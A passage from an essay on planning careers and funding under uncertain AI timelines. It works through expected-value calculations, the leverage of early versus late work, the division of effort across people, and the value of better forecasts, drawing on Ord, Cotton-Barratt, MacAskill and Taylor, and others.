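Toby Ord's book is a simpler case, because it either has time to make a difference or does not. If the book is worth nothing in the 1 in 5 case where it comes too late, its expected value is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1, or 80% of its value if it were certain to have enough time. Compared with an option that takes effect immediately and does the same good whenever AI arrives, the book is the better choice if, given enough time, it would do more than 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as much good. For someone who put the chance of AI arriving within five years at 50%, it would have to do more than twice as much.

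Ord thinks projects often meet that threshold. In the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), he says that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its expected value and still be the right choice if it would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact. He has in mind projects such as founding an organisation or a field of research, though such multiples are much easier to see afterwards. In his essay for Forethought, he estimates more modestly that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should keep it about half the time, because a person's best option is often several times better than their second best.

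The book must be even better if work with immediate results does more good when AI comes early. If such work does three times as much good in that case, its expected value at a 20% chance of early AI is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4. The book must then be 1.4 ÷ 0.8 = 1.75 times as good. For the person who puts the chance at 50%, it must be four times as good. Ord agrees that direct work on AI safety may do more good now than later, and says that in some cases this matters more than the chance of finishing too late.

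The figure of 80% also assumes that a book published in time has its full effect, even if transformative AI arrives a month later. If the book's influence instead builds up evenly over the five years after publication, and the probability of arrival rises steadily from Ord's 20% at five years to his 50% in 2038, the book keeps about 70% of its value. This correction is too small to rule out writing a good book, but it would be larger for something that takes decades to have its effect, such as a new academic discipline.

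The prospect of regret can distort this calculation. Ord accepts a 1 in 5 chance of "kicking myself" over a wasted book, but points out that feeling foolish later is not evidence that the decision was wrong when he made it. Someone who passes up a good project and then sees AI arrive late has lost just as much, but is less likely to notice.

### Plans that use a single date

When people ignore the rest of a forecast, it is most often because they treat the median as a deadline. Their written plans usually schedule everything backwards from a single year, with phrases such as "we have seven years left". The plans don't cover what happens if that year passes uneventfully, and they include no option that would help if AI arrived earlier. One test is to replace the forecast with another that has the same median but is twice as wide. If nothing in the plan would change, the planner has used only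 the median.

Choosing a different percentile does not solve the problem. *AI Risk timelines* (2026) argues that when extinction is at stake, the deadline should be the date by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, which it places in 2026. The post calls for a global treaty against superintelligent AI, and an early deadline is a sensible safety margin for a treaty that has to be in place before AI arrives. But a deadline at the end of 2026 cannot help anyone choose between options that take longer, because the master's degree, the job that starts in January 2027 and Ord's book all score zero.

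Delaney suggests a milder version in *What timelines to act on*. In theory, Delaney says, one should weigh an action's impact at each possible arrival date by the likelihood of that date. As a simplification, Delaney suggests focusing on the 30th percentile, because the reasons to favour early arrival seem a bit stronger. On forecast A, the 30th percentile falls at the end of 2030, when the job beats the degree by 4 units to 2.8, whereas the full calculation makes them almost equal. Moving the date forward assumes some leverage without stating how much, so nobody can compare it with a break-even point. The shortcut is reasonable for deciding what to read about this month, but the full calculation is more appropriate for a two-year commitment.

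A related error is planning only for the most likely period, which planners can do even after writing down a proper distribution. The usual sign is an initial assumption, such as "AI will arrive under the next administration", on which every later estimate depends. The other periods may appear in a chart, but the planner hasn't scored any of the options for them.

*Aspiring AI safety researchers should argmax over AGI* proposes an exercise that partly avoids this. The researcher writes down the chance of AGI arriving in 2027, 2032 and 2042, and, for each date, the plan they would follow if they were certain of it. They then estimate how much each plan would reduce the risk from AI, multiply that by the chance of its date, and follow the plan with the highest result. The plan for a less likely date can therefore be chosen if it would reduce the risk enough. However, the calculation counts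 each plan's benefit only for the date it assumes, as an invented example shows.

| Plan | 2027 (30%) | 2032 (40%) | 2042 (30%) | Score on its own date only | Score on all dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start testing AI models now | 10 | 5 | 4 | 3.0 | 6.2 |
| Rise through a ministry | 0 | 8 | 3 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Found a research field | 0 | 2 | 9 | 2.7 | 3.5 |

A researcher who considers only the most likely date chooses the ministry, which scores 8 in 2032. Someone who does the exercise also chooses the ministry, by 3.2 to 3.0. But testing models is by far the best plan when the researcher also counts its results in 2032 and 2042. The exercise is still a good way to come up with plans, because people are more specific when they imagine being certain of a date. The researcher only has to add the step it leaves out, which is to score every plan on every date.

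The dates used can also mislead. One reader of the post objected that 2027, 2032 and 2042 were poor choices for them because most of their probability fell within the next five years. Someone with that forecast needs shorter periods early on, or a one-year project and a four-year project will look equally timely.

### What work is worth after the milestone

All these calculations need a value for work done after the milestone, and many planners assume it is zero without noticing. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, a post from around January 2023 by an adviser at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, openly assumes zero to see what follows. The adviser used a Metaculus forecast that gave AGI a 41% chance of arriving after January 2029 and a 9% chance of having arrived already. With the 9% excluded, a career delayed by six years would keep 41 ÷ 91, or 45%, of its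 value. The delay would be worthwhile if it made the person a little over twice as effective.

The adviser thought it very unlikely that work after AGI would be totally useless. If it kept 30% of its value, the delayed career would be worth 45% + 0.3 × 55%, or about 62%, and the person would need to become only 1.6 times as effective. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* also argues that a doctorate is more than a delay, because some of doctoral students' research matters before they graduate.

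The tie between the master's degree and the job depends on the same assumption. If AI arrives at the end of 2033 but work in the three years after that keeps half its value, the job gains 1.5 units and the degree gains 2.1. The degree is then worth more, with a total of 9.1 units against 8.5 for the job.

For some work, zero is the right value to assign to results that come after transformative AI arrives. Ord treats that arrival as the deadline for alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, because by his definition such a system could take over the world, and a method for preventing that would come too late. By contrast, much of an official's work on how society should share the benefits of AI can begin only once those benefits exist.

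For someone whose only aim is to earn a living, the relevant date is when employers can use AI in place of people. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk from a project that expects AI to change the economy gradually, argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Ord is more open to a sudden jump in ability, but he compares even a superintelligent system to a brilliant new graduate who still lacks experience and other people's trust. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he estimates that such a system could take between six months and 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job. That range is too wide to give a date, but it makes "no delay" a poor default assumption for a senior lawyer or manager.

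In a written plan, the error usually appears as a column of benefits that stops at the milestone, or as a count of "years of impact left" applied to every kind of work. The planner should add a period after the milestone and estimate each option's benefit in that period, even if the estimate is zero. If raising an estimate from 0 to 0.3 reverses the ranking of the options, the planner needs to think harder about what the work is for.

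## Whether to plan for early or late arrival

Whether to plan for early or late arrival depends on how likely each is and how much good the effort would do in each case. Someone who gives early arrival a 25% chance and late arrival a 75% chance should work on early arrival if their effort would do more than three times as much good there. People who agree about dates often disagree about how much more good effort would do under one than the other.

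Nearly everyone who writes about leverage wants to prevent an AI catastrophe or improve what follows AI's arrival, so their arguments are about that kind of work and matter much less to someone deciding how to earn a living.

### Reasons to work on early arrival

An extra person adds more to a small effort than to a large one, and if AI arrives soon, fewer people will have had time to work on its risks. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, put this into a formula. He argued that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the work done, so each doubling of the work adds the same amount. The value of one extra unit is then proportional to 1/r, where r is all the work that people will do before the deadline. The value of extra work on early arrival (S, for soon) relative to late arrival (L) is

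v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

where p is the probability of each case and n is how well work done today suits the problem that people will eventually face. Cotton-Barratt counted the next 20 years as early and the 50 after that as late. He collected estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the medians for the three ratios were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. They multiply to 3.3, so extra work on early arrival looked about three times as valuable, even though early arrival looked less than a quarter as likely.

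Even fairly modest growth can make the last ratio large. In a January 2026 Forethought note on leverage, the philosopher Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor put the past growth of the effective altruism movement, to which many people in AI safety belong, at 10–25% a year. If the total work on AI risk grows by 20% a year, it will be 1.2⁸ ≈ 4.3 times as large at the end of 2035 as at the end of 2027. On Cotton-Barratt's assumption, an extra unit of work today is then worth about four times as much if AI arrives on the earlier date.

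People also know more about the near future. If AI research becomes fully automated in 2027, one of today's leading companies will very likely have done it, with techniques much like today's. By 2035, different companies or a different country may lead. Ord called this difficulty in seeing far ahead "nearsightedness" in his 2014 paper *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. He thought that specific research on a distant risk could have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, because the researcher could easily pick the wrong risk or method.

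Early arrival is probably more dangerous too, since institutions have less time to prepare. Delaney points out that if the overall risk is low, much of it probably comes from unusually early dates. Suppose early arrival has a 25% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe, while late arrival has a 75% chance of happening and a 4% chance of ending in catastrophe. Early arrival then contributes 7.5 percentage points of risk and late arrival contributes 3, so over 70% of the risk comes from early arrival even though it is less likely. MacAskill and Taylor give one reason to doubt that early arrival is more dangerous. Today's AI systems learn from human text, which may make it unusually easy to train them to act on human values, and a later kind of AI might lack that advantage.

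Preparation for later arrival dates can often wait until the earlier dates have passed, when it is too late to prepare for those. Suppose a team of ten thinks AI is equally likely to arrive in four years or in eight. If all ten work on the four-year case first and AI doesn't arrive, they can spend the next four years on the eight-year case, and each case gets 40 person-years. If they split evenly for the first four years and then all work on the late case, the early case gets 20 person-years and the late case gets 60.

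### Reasons to work on late arrival

The team's plan fails if the eight-year case needs something that takes more than four years to build. Officials need years to become senior, and some treaties and research have to proceed one step at a time. Other work has to start early because its results multiply. Ord wrote in 2014 that an hour spent building a movement early on could well produce a hundred hours of work later.

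Cotton-Barratt's second model covers work of this kind. It assumes that extra work today attracts more work, so that raising the total by 1% now leaves it 1% higher at every later date. The field's growth then no longer favours early arrival, because the extra work grows with it. Early arrival's only remaining advantage is that people had done less work on it up to then, so an extra unit was a larger percentage of the total. The researchers' median estimate of that advantage was 3, and 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on late arrival about one and a half times as valuable as work on early arrival.

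Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two models. Planners can ask which model their work more closely resembles. A safety test that one company runs once is more like the first, while training ten researchers who go on to train others is more like the second.

Political conditions may improve if AI arrives later. Delaney notes that if the current US administration is unusually unlikely to listen to advocates of AI regulation, a later arrival gives those advocates a better chance. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord adds that mass unemployment could make slowing AI popular with voters. But many people in AI safety now work at or with the leading companies, and MacAskill and Taylor expect them to have less influence if a government runs the leading project, and less still if that government is China's.

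Another of Delaney's arguments for late arrival applies to people who think catastrophe very likely. They may want to work on the cases where success is possible, which may be mostly those where AI arrives late. This argument and the argument that early arrival deserves more work because it is more dangerous can both come from the same S-shaped curve, although they seem to conflict. If the chance of success, P, follows a logistic curve as effort increases, a little extra effort raises P in proportion to P × (1 − P). That product is greatest when P is 50% and close to zero when P is near 0% or 100%. The table shows two invented people.

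| | Chance of success if AI is early | Chance of success if AI is late | P × (1 − P), early and late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 60% | 95% | 0.24 and 0.05 |
| Pessimist | 2% | 40% | 0.02 and 0.24 |

The optimist and the pessimist agree that early arrival is more dangerous. If they also think early and late arrival are equally likely, the optimist should prepare for early arrival and the pessimist for late arrival.

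The pessimist can easily misuse this argument. If AI comes late mainly because people succeed in slowing it down, somebody has to do that work soon. A pessimist who plans as if AI is 20 years away may be relying on a slowdown while doing nothing to bring it about.

### MacAskill and Taylor's estimate

MacAskill and Taylor compare three dates for the full automation of AI research. If it happens by the end of 2027, they expect a current American front-runner to get there first and capabilities to rise very fast afterwards. Few governments or industries outside software would have adopted much AI by then, and there would be no binding international agreements. If it happens by the end of 2035, the United States would probably still lead, but China might, and society would have had about a decade to get used to AI at least as capable as that of early 2026. If it happens by the end of 2045, the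 two countries would be about equally likely to lead. Progress after automation would probably be slower, which might leave time to assign many human-level AI workers to safety problems.

They then divide the good a planner can do into two parts. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, a newsletter version of the note, includes the formula, which in slightly simpler symbols is

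gain = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

P is the chance of avoiding an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humanity. K is the value of the future if there is no takeover, on a scale where 0 is the value of a takeover and 1 is the value of the best achievable future. P₀ and K₀ are the values without the planner's work, and P₁ and K₁ are the values with it. The first term of the sum is the gain from preventing a takeover, and the second is the gain from improving a future without one.

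People who argue about leverage usually consider only how much they can reduce the risk (P₁ − P₀). MacAskill and Taylor's main point is that K₀ matters just as much, because preventing a takeover does less good if the future would go badly anyway. Each of them estimated K₀ by multiplying four probabilities, each conditional on success in the rows above it.

| Chance of | Taylor: 2027, 2035, 2045 | MacAskill: 2027, 2035, 2045 |
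|---|---|---|
| Avoiding rule by fewer than 20 people | 76%, 80%, 75% | 80.1%, 86.5%, 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war | 97%, 96%, 95% | 98.5%, 97%, 95.5% |
| Power going to people with good enough values | 57%, 65%, 55% | 16%, 19.5%, 13.7% |
| Avoiding later failures of reflection or compromise | 50%, 55%, 40% | 34.5%, 41.6%, 40.1% |
| **Value of the future (K₀)** | **0.21, 0.27, 0.14** | **0.044, 0.068, 0.043** |

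Taylor's calculation of her 76% is an example of how they reached such numbers. For 2027, she gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive lead over every other country, with a 22% risk of a coup if it does. She gives China a 10% chance of such a lead, with a 50% risk of extreme concentration of power. The total risk is 0.85 × 22% + 0.10 × 50%, or about 24%, which leaves 76%. For later dates, she lowers the risk of an American coup but raises the chance of a Chinese lead, so her estimate is best for the middle date.

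On these estimates, the future is worth about 30% more (Taylor) or 50% more (MacAskill) if automation comes in 2035 than in 2027. On MacAskill's estimate, reducing the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case would do as much good as reducing it by 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once meet that condition. If AI comes early, the field will be short of skilled people, and the few it has can make a large difference. Funders are in the opposite position, because nobody can train researchers and build organisations fast enough to spend tens of billions of dollars well by the end of 2027. With more time, funders could expand projects gradually and perhaps pay for many AI workers. MacAskill and Taylor therefore suggest that researchers who want to prevent a takeover concentrate on early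 dates and that funders concentrate on dates nearer 2035. Concentrating on later dates does not necessarily mean saving the money until then.

They tentatively suggest that people who want to improve a future without an AI takeover plan for dates around 2045. Such work is wasted if AI takes over, and they think a takeover is less likely if AI comes late. But they are unsure at which date a planner could improve the future most, and Taylor's own figures support planning for early arrival for one important problem, an American coup. Her figures imply a coup risk of 0.85 × 22%, or about 19%, if AI arrives in 2027, but only about 2% if it arrives in 2045, so someone who works on preventing coups has far more risk to reduce if AI comes early.

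All these numbers are rough personal judgements, as Taylor and MacAskill say themselves. Their ratios are reassuringly similar, even though Taylor's values for the future are three to five times MacAskill's. But the ratios come mostly from the last two probabilities. Taylor calls her figures for both "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is "particularly un-confident" about the last one. If those two probabilities were the same at every date, the future would be worth only 4–6% more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, and the threshold of 1.5 points would fall below 1.1. There also seems to be an arithmetic error, since Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.16 instead of 0.14.

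The note is also partly out of date. According to the note, work against takeover has the most leverage if AI is two to ten years away, and in January the end of 2027 was almost two years away. That date is now 13 months away, so fewer projects can still make a difference by then, but many forecasters consider AI by then more likely than they did in January. Planners have to take both changes into account, because the two-to-ten-year range leaves out probability. A researcher who could reduce the risk by 3 percentage points if AI arrives in 2027, and by 1 point if it arrives in 2035, has three times the leverage in the 2027 case and should work on that case if it is at least a third as likely as the other.

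### Whether people already bet too much on early arrival

Ord thinks governments, universities and civil society should do more about early arrival. But in *Broad Timelines* he writes that people who already work on AI risk are hedging strongly against it, and may even be betting on it. He sees many more appeals for work that pays off within a year or two than for work that takes a decade, though he isn't sure, because it is hard to know what everyone is working on. Delaney also suggests measuring how much effort goes towards each date.

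One reader of the essay, who saw a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five, replied that most people should still focus on early arrival. The reader expected work aimed at early arrival to be nearly as useful if AI arrives late, and thought that work aimed at late arrival transfers less well. MacAskill and Taylor partly agree, because people who work on early arrival build a research community that can move on to other problems.

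Only some work done for early arrival is likely to remain useful if AI arrives late. A method for detecting deception in AI models may be useful for many years, as may the people who learned to develop it. But a relationship with one official may be worthless after an election, and a plan based on one company's current structure may be worthless after a merger. Public warnings that name a year can even do harm if the predicted event doesn't happen by then. Some long-term work is also useful if AI arrives early. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that even "hopelessly incomplete" research agendas could guide AI systems that take over the research.

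A simple calculation shows how much the reply proves. Let early-focused work be worth 1 if AI comes early and a fraction t of that if AI comes late. Let late-focused work be worth nothing if AI comes early and k if it comes late. If the chance of early arrival is p, the early-focused work is better when

k < t + p ÷ (1 − p)

Suppose early arrival has a 25% chance, and early-focused work keeps 80% of its value if AI arrives late. Late-focused work then has to be at least 13% better in the late case to be worth choosing (0.8 + 0.33 = 1.13). If the chance of early arrival is 50%, it has to be at least 80% better. The reply is therefore a good argument against ordinary long-term projects but a weak one against exceptional ones, such as founding a field of research, which Ord thinks can have 10 or 100 times the impact of the alternatives.

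### Dividing the dates between people

A community has to prepare for every plausible arrival date, but each member can prepare for only some of them. In Ord's example, a town beside a volcano needs an evacuation plan in case of an eruption within a year and earthworks to divert the lava in case of a later one, and different people can work on each. Cotton-Barratt similarly preferred a set of separate efforts to a single strategy meant to handle both early and late arrival.

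Delaney says that even if they all accept the same forecast, staff at leading AI companies and people in key government posts should focus on very early arrival, and high-school students on later dates. The next table gives invented values for two such people. Each figure is how much good the person would do if AI arrived at the date they had prepared for. If it arrived at the other date, their preparation would do no good.

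| | Prepares for early arrival | Prepares for late arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia, safety engineer at an AI company | 10 | 6 |
| Owen, aged 17 | 1 | 5 |

If each date has a 50% chance and both people prepare for early arrival, their expected total is 0.5 × 11, or 5.5. It is also 5.5 if both prepare for late arrival, or if both split their time equally between the two. If Nadia prepares for early arrival and Owen for late arrival, their expected total is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5, or 7.5.

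Nadia and Owen can disagree about the forecast and still choose well. Nadia should prepare for early arrival whenever its chance is above 37.5%, and Owen should prepare for late arrival unless the chance of early arrival is above 83%. If their estimates both fall between those figures, arguing about dates would not change what either of them should do. Nadia's being better at both tasks is not a reason for Owen to copy her.

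Communities often make the mistake of giving everyone the same advice or treating a respected person's choice as evidence about the best date to plan for. A 17-year-old who hears that the best researchers have left other work to prepare for arrival in 2027 may leave school for work they are still a beginner at. Owen should ask what someone of his age and skills can do at each date, and how many similar people have already chosen that date, because each extra person adds less. A funder should instead ask which plausible date nobody is preparing for. For late arrival, MacAskill and Taylor suggest work such as outreach to students, support for candidates for junior political office and building up AI safety research in China. For early arrival, they suggest detailed plans for reducing risk with techniques that are ready to use.

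### Leverage estimates that protect a choice

There are respectable arguments for both early and late arrival, so a planner can find a leverage estimate to support almost any choice. Among the estimates that Cotton-Barratt collected, combining the lowest answers for all three ratios makes work on late arrival about eight times as valuable as work on early arrival, while combining the highest makes work on early arrival about 150 times as valuable. He warned that replacing one person's estimates with another's might reverse the conclusion.

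Hanna, a hypothetical law student, wants to finish a three-year degree that will help only if AI comes late. In January she gives early arrival a 20% chance and assumes that early and late work have equal leverage, so early arrival gets a quarter of the weight of late arrival, and she stays in the degree. By November she gives early arrival a 50% chance. She now says there is little anyone can do if AI comes early, and sets the leverage of early work at a quarter of that of late work. The weights are 0.5 × 0.25 and 0.5, so early arrival still gets a quarter of the weight of late arrival, because her new leverage estimate exactly cancels the change in her forecast.

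People had many chances to make the same adjustment this year. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls that he recorded a video on why many experts had moved to later dates, but opinion started shifting again before he published it. A planner whose forecast changed twice while their plan stayed the same should check whether changes in their leverage estimates offset the changes in their forecast.

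Hanna may still have a good reason for changing her estimate, since some projects do become impossible as a date gets closer. She can check by trying to name work on early arrival that she could have done in January but can't do now. If she can't name any, she has no reason for the change. She can also work out the break-even leverage for her degree, then ask someone who doesn't know which answer she prefers to estimate the actual leverage. She can also apply her estimate to another person. If early work does so little good, she should advise a classmate to turn down a job testing AI models that starts next month. If she would tell the classmate to take it, she must either explain why her own work would achieve so much less or stop using the estimate to defend her degree.

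An engineer who wants a well-paid job at an AI company may likewise argue that hardly anyone is preparing for early arrival, even though 300 qualified people have applied for the post. The engineer would add only the difference between their work and that of the person the company would otherwise hire. If that difference is small, taking the job does little extra good, even if early arrival has high leverage.

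## When a better forecast is worth the effort

Improving a forecast takes time that the planner could spend acting, and it helps only if some plausible finding would change what the planner does. The value of information is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if one learns something before making it. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) calculates it by subtracting the expected result of the best choice available now from the expected result of choosing after the information arrives.

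### Finding the switching point

Ines, the engineer choosing between a job and a doctorate, rates the job at 6 no matter when the milestone comes. She rates the doctorate at 1 if the milestone comes within five years and 9 if it comes later. At even odds, the doctorate averages 5, so she takes the job.

To find out whether a better forecast could help her, she first needs the probability at which she would switch. Doctors face the same problem when they have to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the standard formula:

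p* = 1 ÷ (1 + B/H)

B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. For Ines, early arrival corresponds to the disease and the job to the treatment. The job is better by 6 − 1 = 5 if the milestone comes early and worse by 9 − 6 = 3 if it comes late. The switching point is 1 ÷ (1 + 5/3), or 37.5%. She should take the job if the probability of early arrival is higher than that, and the doctorate if it is lower.

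With a perfect forecast, Ines would take the job if the milestone was coming early and the doctorate if it was coming late. Her average would be 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 9 = 7.5. That is 1.5 more than the job alone, so no research on timelines can be worth more than 1.5 to her.

Real research is worth much less. Suppose she could do a study whose result is either "early" or "late", with a 70% chance of being right in either case. Starting from 50%, a "late" result would lower her estimate to 30%, at which the doctorate averages 6.6, 0.6 more than the job. She has a 50% chance of getting that result, so the study is worth 0.3. If the study had only a 60% chance of being right, her estimate would end at 40% or 60%. Both are above 37.5%, so she would choose the job either way, and the study would be worth nothing even though it taught her something about AI.

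| Ines's chance of early arrival | Best choice now | Value of a perfect forecast | Value of the 70% study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Doctorate | 1.0 | 0 |
| 37.5% | Tie | 1.9 | 0.75 |
| 50% | Job | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 80% | Job | 0.6 | 0 |

Information is worth most at the switching point, which need not be 50%. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes two further thresholds that doctors use. They should rule the disease out without a test if its probability is below the lower threshold, and treat without a test if it is above the upper one. For the 70% study, Ines's thresholds are about 20% and 58%. If her estimate is outside that range, she should choose without doing the study. The range is narrower if the study takes time or money.

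Another input may be more worth studying than the date. Jackson and colleagues also calculate the value of learning each uncertain quantity separately. Suppose Ines's 6 for the job is the average of two equally likely cases: 9 if the team can delay the release of a dangerous model and 3 if it can't. She could find out which is true by calling someone on the team. She would then take the job if it's worth 9 and otherwise the doctorate, which is worth 5. That averages 7, compared with 6 if she doesn't call, so the call is worth 1.0, more than three times as much as the study of timelines.

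### How far more study moves a forecast

The next step is to guess where further study might leave the estimate. The possible results have to average out to the present figure, because someone who expects to become more confident in early arrival should already be more confident. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) gives an example that could describe someone who puts early arrival at 60% and sees a one-half chance of moving to 80%, a one-quarter chance of staying at 60% and a one-quarter chance of falling to 20%. In that position, only the fall to 20% would change Ines's choice.

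News has moved recent forecasts more than analysis has. Early in 2026, Lifland's median for full coding automation went from early 2032 to mid-2030. AI Futures Project attributes this mainly to new AI models, which continued the fast growth in the length of tasks that AI can do. The group then spent months adding two more methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. In August, it reported that its timelines "haven't changed much", although Kokotajlo's median had come forward by about half a year. The new methods mainly added confidence, because all three methods gave similar dates. An amateur would probably have learned more from reading the group's update than from spending those months building a model.

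Waiting a year for more data may not narrow the range. When a reader asked about this, AI Futures Project replied that uncertainty should shrink on average but could easily grow. If progress looks slower than expected, the remaining probability spreads over more years.

A year of scoring forecasters may not show whom to trust. In a comment on *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, the organiser of a yearly AI forecasting survey noted that people who expected AGI before 2030 had done about as well as those who expected it later.

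### What the delay costs

A study is worth doing only if its value exceeds what the planner loses while doing it. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* (Hagiwara, Paoli and colleagues, 2022) compares two tests for a regulator deciding whether to restrict a hypothetical chemical. One test takes a year, and the other is more precise but takes five. If both gave immediate results, the precise test would be worth $36.7 billion and the quick one $31.4 billion. Once the harm to health during the wait is included, the quick test is worth more, at $28.9 billion compared with $23.1 billion.

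That regulator does nothing until it is fairly sure of the risk, so even a slow test looks worthwhile to it. Hagiwara and colleagues also model a regulator that weighs costs against benefits and can act at once. In one scenario, waiting five years for perfect information leaves this regulator about $2 billion worse off than acting on what it already knows. People who think they can't choose until the timelines are clearer are behaving like the first regulator and will overvalue research for the same reason.

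If the value of Ines's job builds up evenly over five years, she loses 0.1 for each month she delays. The 70% study is worth 0.3, so it is only worth doing if it takes less than three months. The employer might also give the job to someone else while she studies, leaving her with the doctorate, valued at 5. A 23% chance of that would cancel the study's value even if she lost nothing else from the delay. She could avoid most of these losses by starting the job and reading about timelines in the evenings, provided the university would hold her place.

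### A funder unsure between 2027 and 2039

Cook applied the same reasoning to a much larger decision, using Cook and Corlouer's model of when a funder should spend money on AI risk. The funder is unsure between two forecasts of AGI, one with a median of 2027 and one from the Metaculus community with a median of 2039. The funder chooses the spending schedule that gives the best chance of AGI going well, with later success discounted.

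Suppose the funder's credence in the earlier forecast changes from p to q. The gain from the change is

U(S_q) − U(S_p)

where S_p and S_q are the best schedules at each credence, and U is the value of a schedule judged by the new credence, q. The gain can't be negative, because S_q is by definition the best schedule at q.

According to the post's summary, switching from near-certainty in the later forecast to near-certainty in the earlier one raises the value by 40%, and switching the other way raises it by 20%. The body of the post has slightly different figures for two versions of the model.

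| Change of mind | Summary | Version based on money | Version based on staff and skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2039 to 2027 | 40% | 35% | 45% |
| From 2027 to 2039 | 20% | 20% | 18% |

The summary's figures are close to the averages of the two versions. According to Cook's list of results, people who are very confident in the earlier forecast have the most to gain from changing their minds, but in the table, people who start with the later one gain more. It is therefore safer to rely on the rough size of the gains than on which group gains more.

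Shifts of less than 10 percentage points gained the funder almost nothing, and Cook adds that even moving between 40% and 60% gained very little. One would expect this when a plan can be adjusted smoothly, because near the best schedule the loss grows roughly with the square of the error, so small errors do little harm. By that rule, a 10-point shift is worth about a hundredth as much as a complete reversal, or 0.4% compared with 40%.

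An appendix to the post compares such gains with the time spent studying. In a simplified version, a person has T years left and could study full-time for s years to become a fraction g more effective. The study is worthwhile if s is less than T × g ÷ (1 + g). With five years left, a gain of 40% would justify up to 17 months of study, but a gain of 0.4% would justify only about a week. Because nobody knows in advance that they will change their mind completely, the calculation should use the expected gain. A 10% chance of a 40% gain is an expected gain of 4%, which would justify about ten weeks.

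The inputs are badly dated. The earlier forecast gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2025, and the Metaculus forecast has since moved earlier than 2039. Cook also guessed many of the other parameters, so funders today can't rely on the exact percentages. The method still works with new forecasts, and the reason that small shifts matter little does not depend on the dates.

Cook also found that the largest gains from a better forecast were about the same size as the gain from moving the community's actual spending to the best schedule. In Cook's view, funders in 2022 were spending too slowly even for the later forecast, so they could have improved their plans by spending faster, without settling which forecast was right.

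### Whether timelines get too much attention

Miles Brundage, who then worked on policy at OpenAI, argued in *Why AGI timeline research discourse might be overrated* (2022) that further work on timelines had diminishing returns. Surveys and expert statements had already shown that AGI this century was a serious possibility, and slightly better evidence would not persuade those who still doubted it. Most of the useful work, such as better risk assessment, regulation and basic safety research, was needed whatever the date. He also thought that too much speculation about dates could damage the reputations of the people doing it.

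Brundage's best evidence came from about a decade of AI policy work, in which he had seen few cases where a more confident forecast would have helped. He and his colleagues had been confident that AI would get much better at producing language and images between 2020 and 2022, but knowing this "didn't help us prepare *that* much". People still had to examine each system once it existed and coordinate with other organisations.

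Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, and thinks the danger has been clear enough to act on since at least 2023. In *Enough about AI timelines* (2025), she writes that a project is "probably too finicky to be working on" if every small change in the forecast can upset it. She has seen people drop projects that would peak in 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones, which turned out to be worse. They had ignored what the first project would have achieved before its peak.

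Ryan Greenblatt made a narrower version of this claim, also in 2025. He thought that a median forecast of 15 years and one of six years called for much the same actions, but that strategy should change substantially if the chance of fully automated AI research within three years rose from 20% to 50%. John Wentworth has made the related claim that timelines mostly don't matter to alignment research.

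In a reply to Brundage's post, Carl Shulman argued that the date of AGI does matter for projects that could use up a funder's whole budget, such as backing a leading AI company. If such a project helps only when AGI arrives within ten years, doubling the estimated chance of that justifies paying twice as much for the same result. Brundage accepted this as a prominent counterexample, though he thought backing a company could also make sense if AGI arrives later.

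Replying to Elmore, the commenter tlevin listed other decisions, including when philanthropists should spend and whether to go to graduate school. The arguments for saving money weaken if the key choices are only a few years away. The choice to study can also depend on when automation arrives. In the comparison of a master's degree with a job in *Timelines to what?*, the degree is the better option at equal leverage if full automation has a 25% chance of arriving before 2029, but the job is better if that chance is 50%.

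Both tlevin and another commenter, OscarD, also mentioned the current US presidential term. Suppose a lobbyist can build contacts in only one party and would be twice as effective among Democrats. Republicans hold the presidency until January 2029, and OscarD gives Democrats about a 50% chance of holding it afterwards. Let p be the chance that the important decisions come before January 2029. Counting only the presidency, Republican contacts are worth p + 0.5 × (1 − p), and Democratic contacts are worth 2 × 0.5 × (1 − p). The two are equal when p is one-third.

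If the important decisions come when AI does, Democratic contacts score higher than Republican ones, 0.72 to 0.64, under Kokotajlo's January forecast of a 28% chance that AI arrives during the current term. At 50%, Republican contacts score higher, 0.75 to 0.50. A lobbyist who followed the forecasts this year could therefore have had good reason to change plans.

The critics are right that small changes in forecasts don't justify changing plans. If every update reverses someone's choice, the options must be nearly equal, so choosing the worse one does little harm, and switching back and forth does more. Todd, replying to Elmore, also opposed month-to-month adjustments, but he thought timelines had shortened enough between 2022 and 2024 for many people to reassess their plans.

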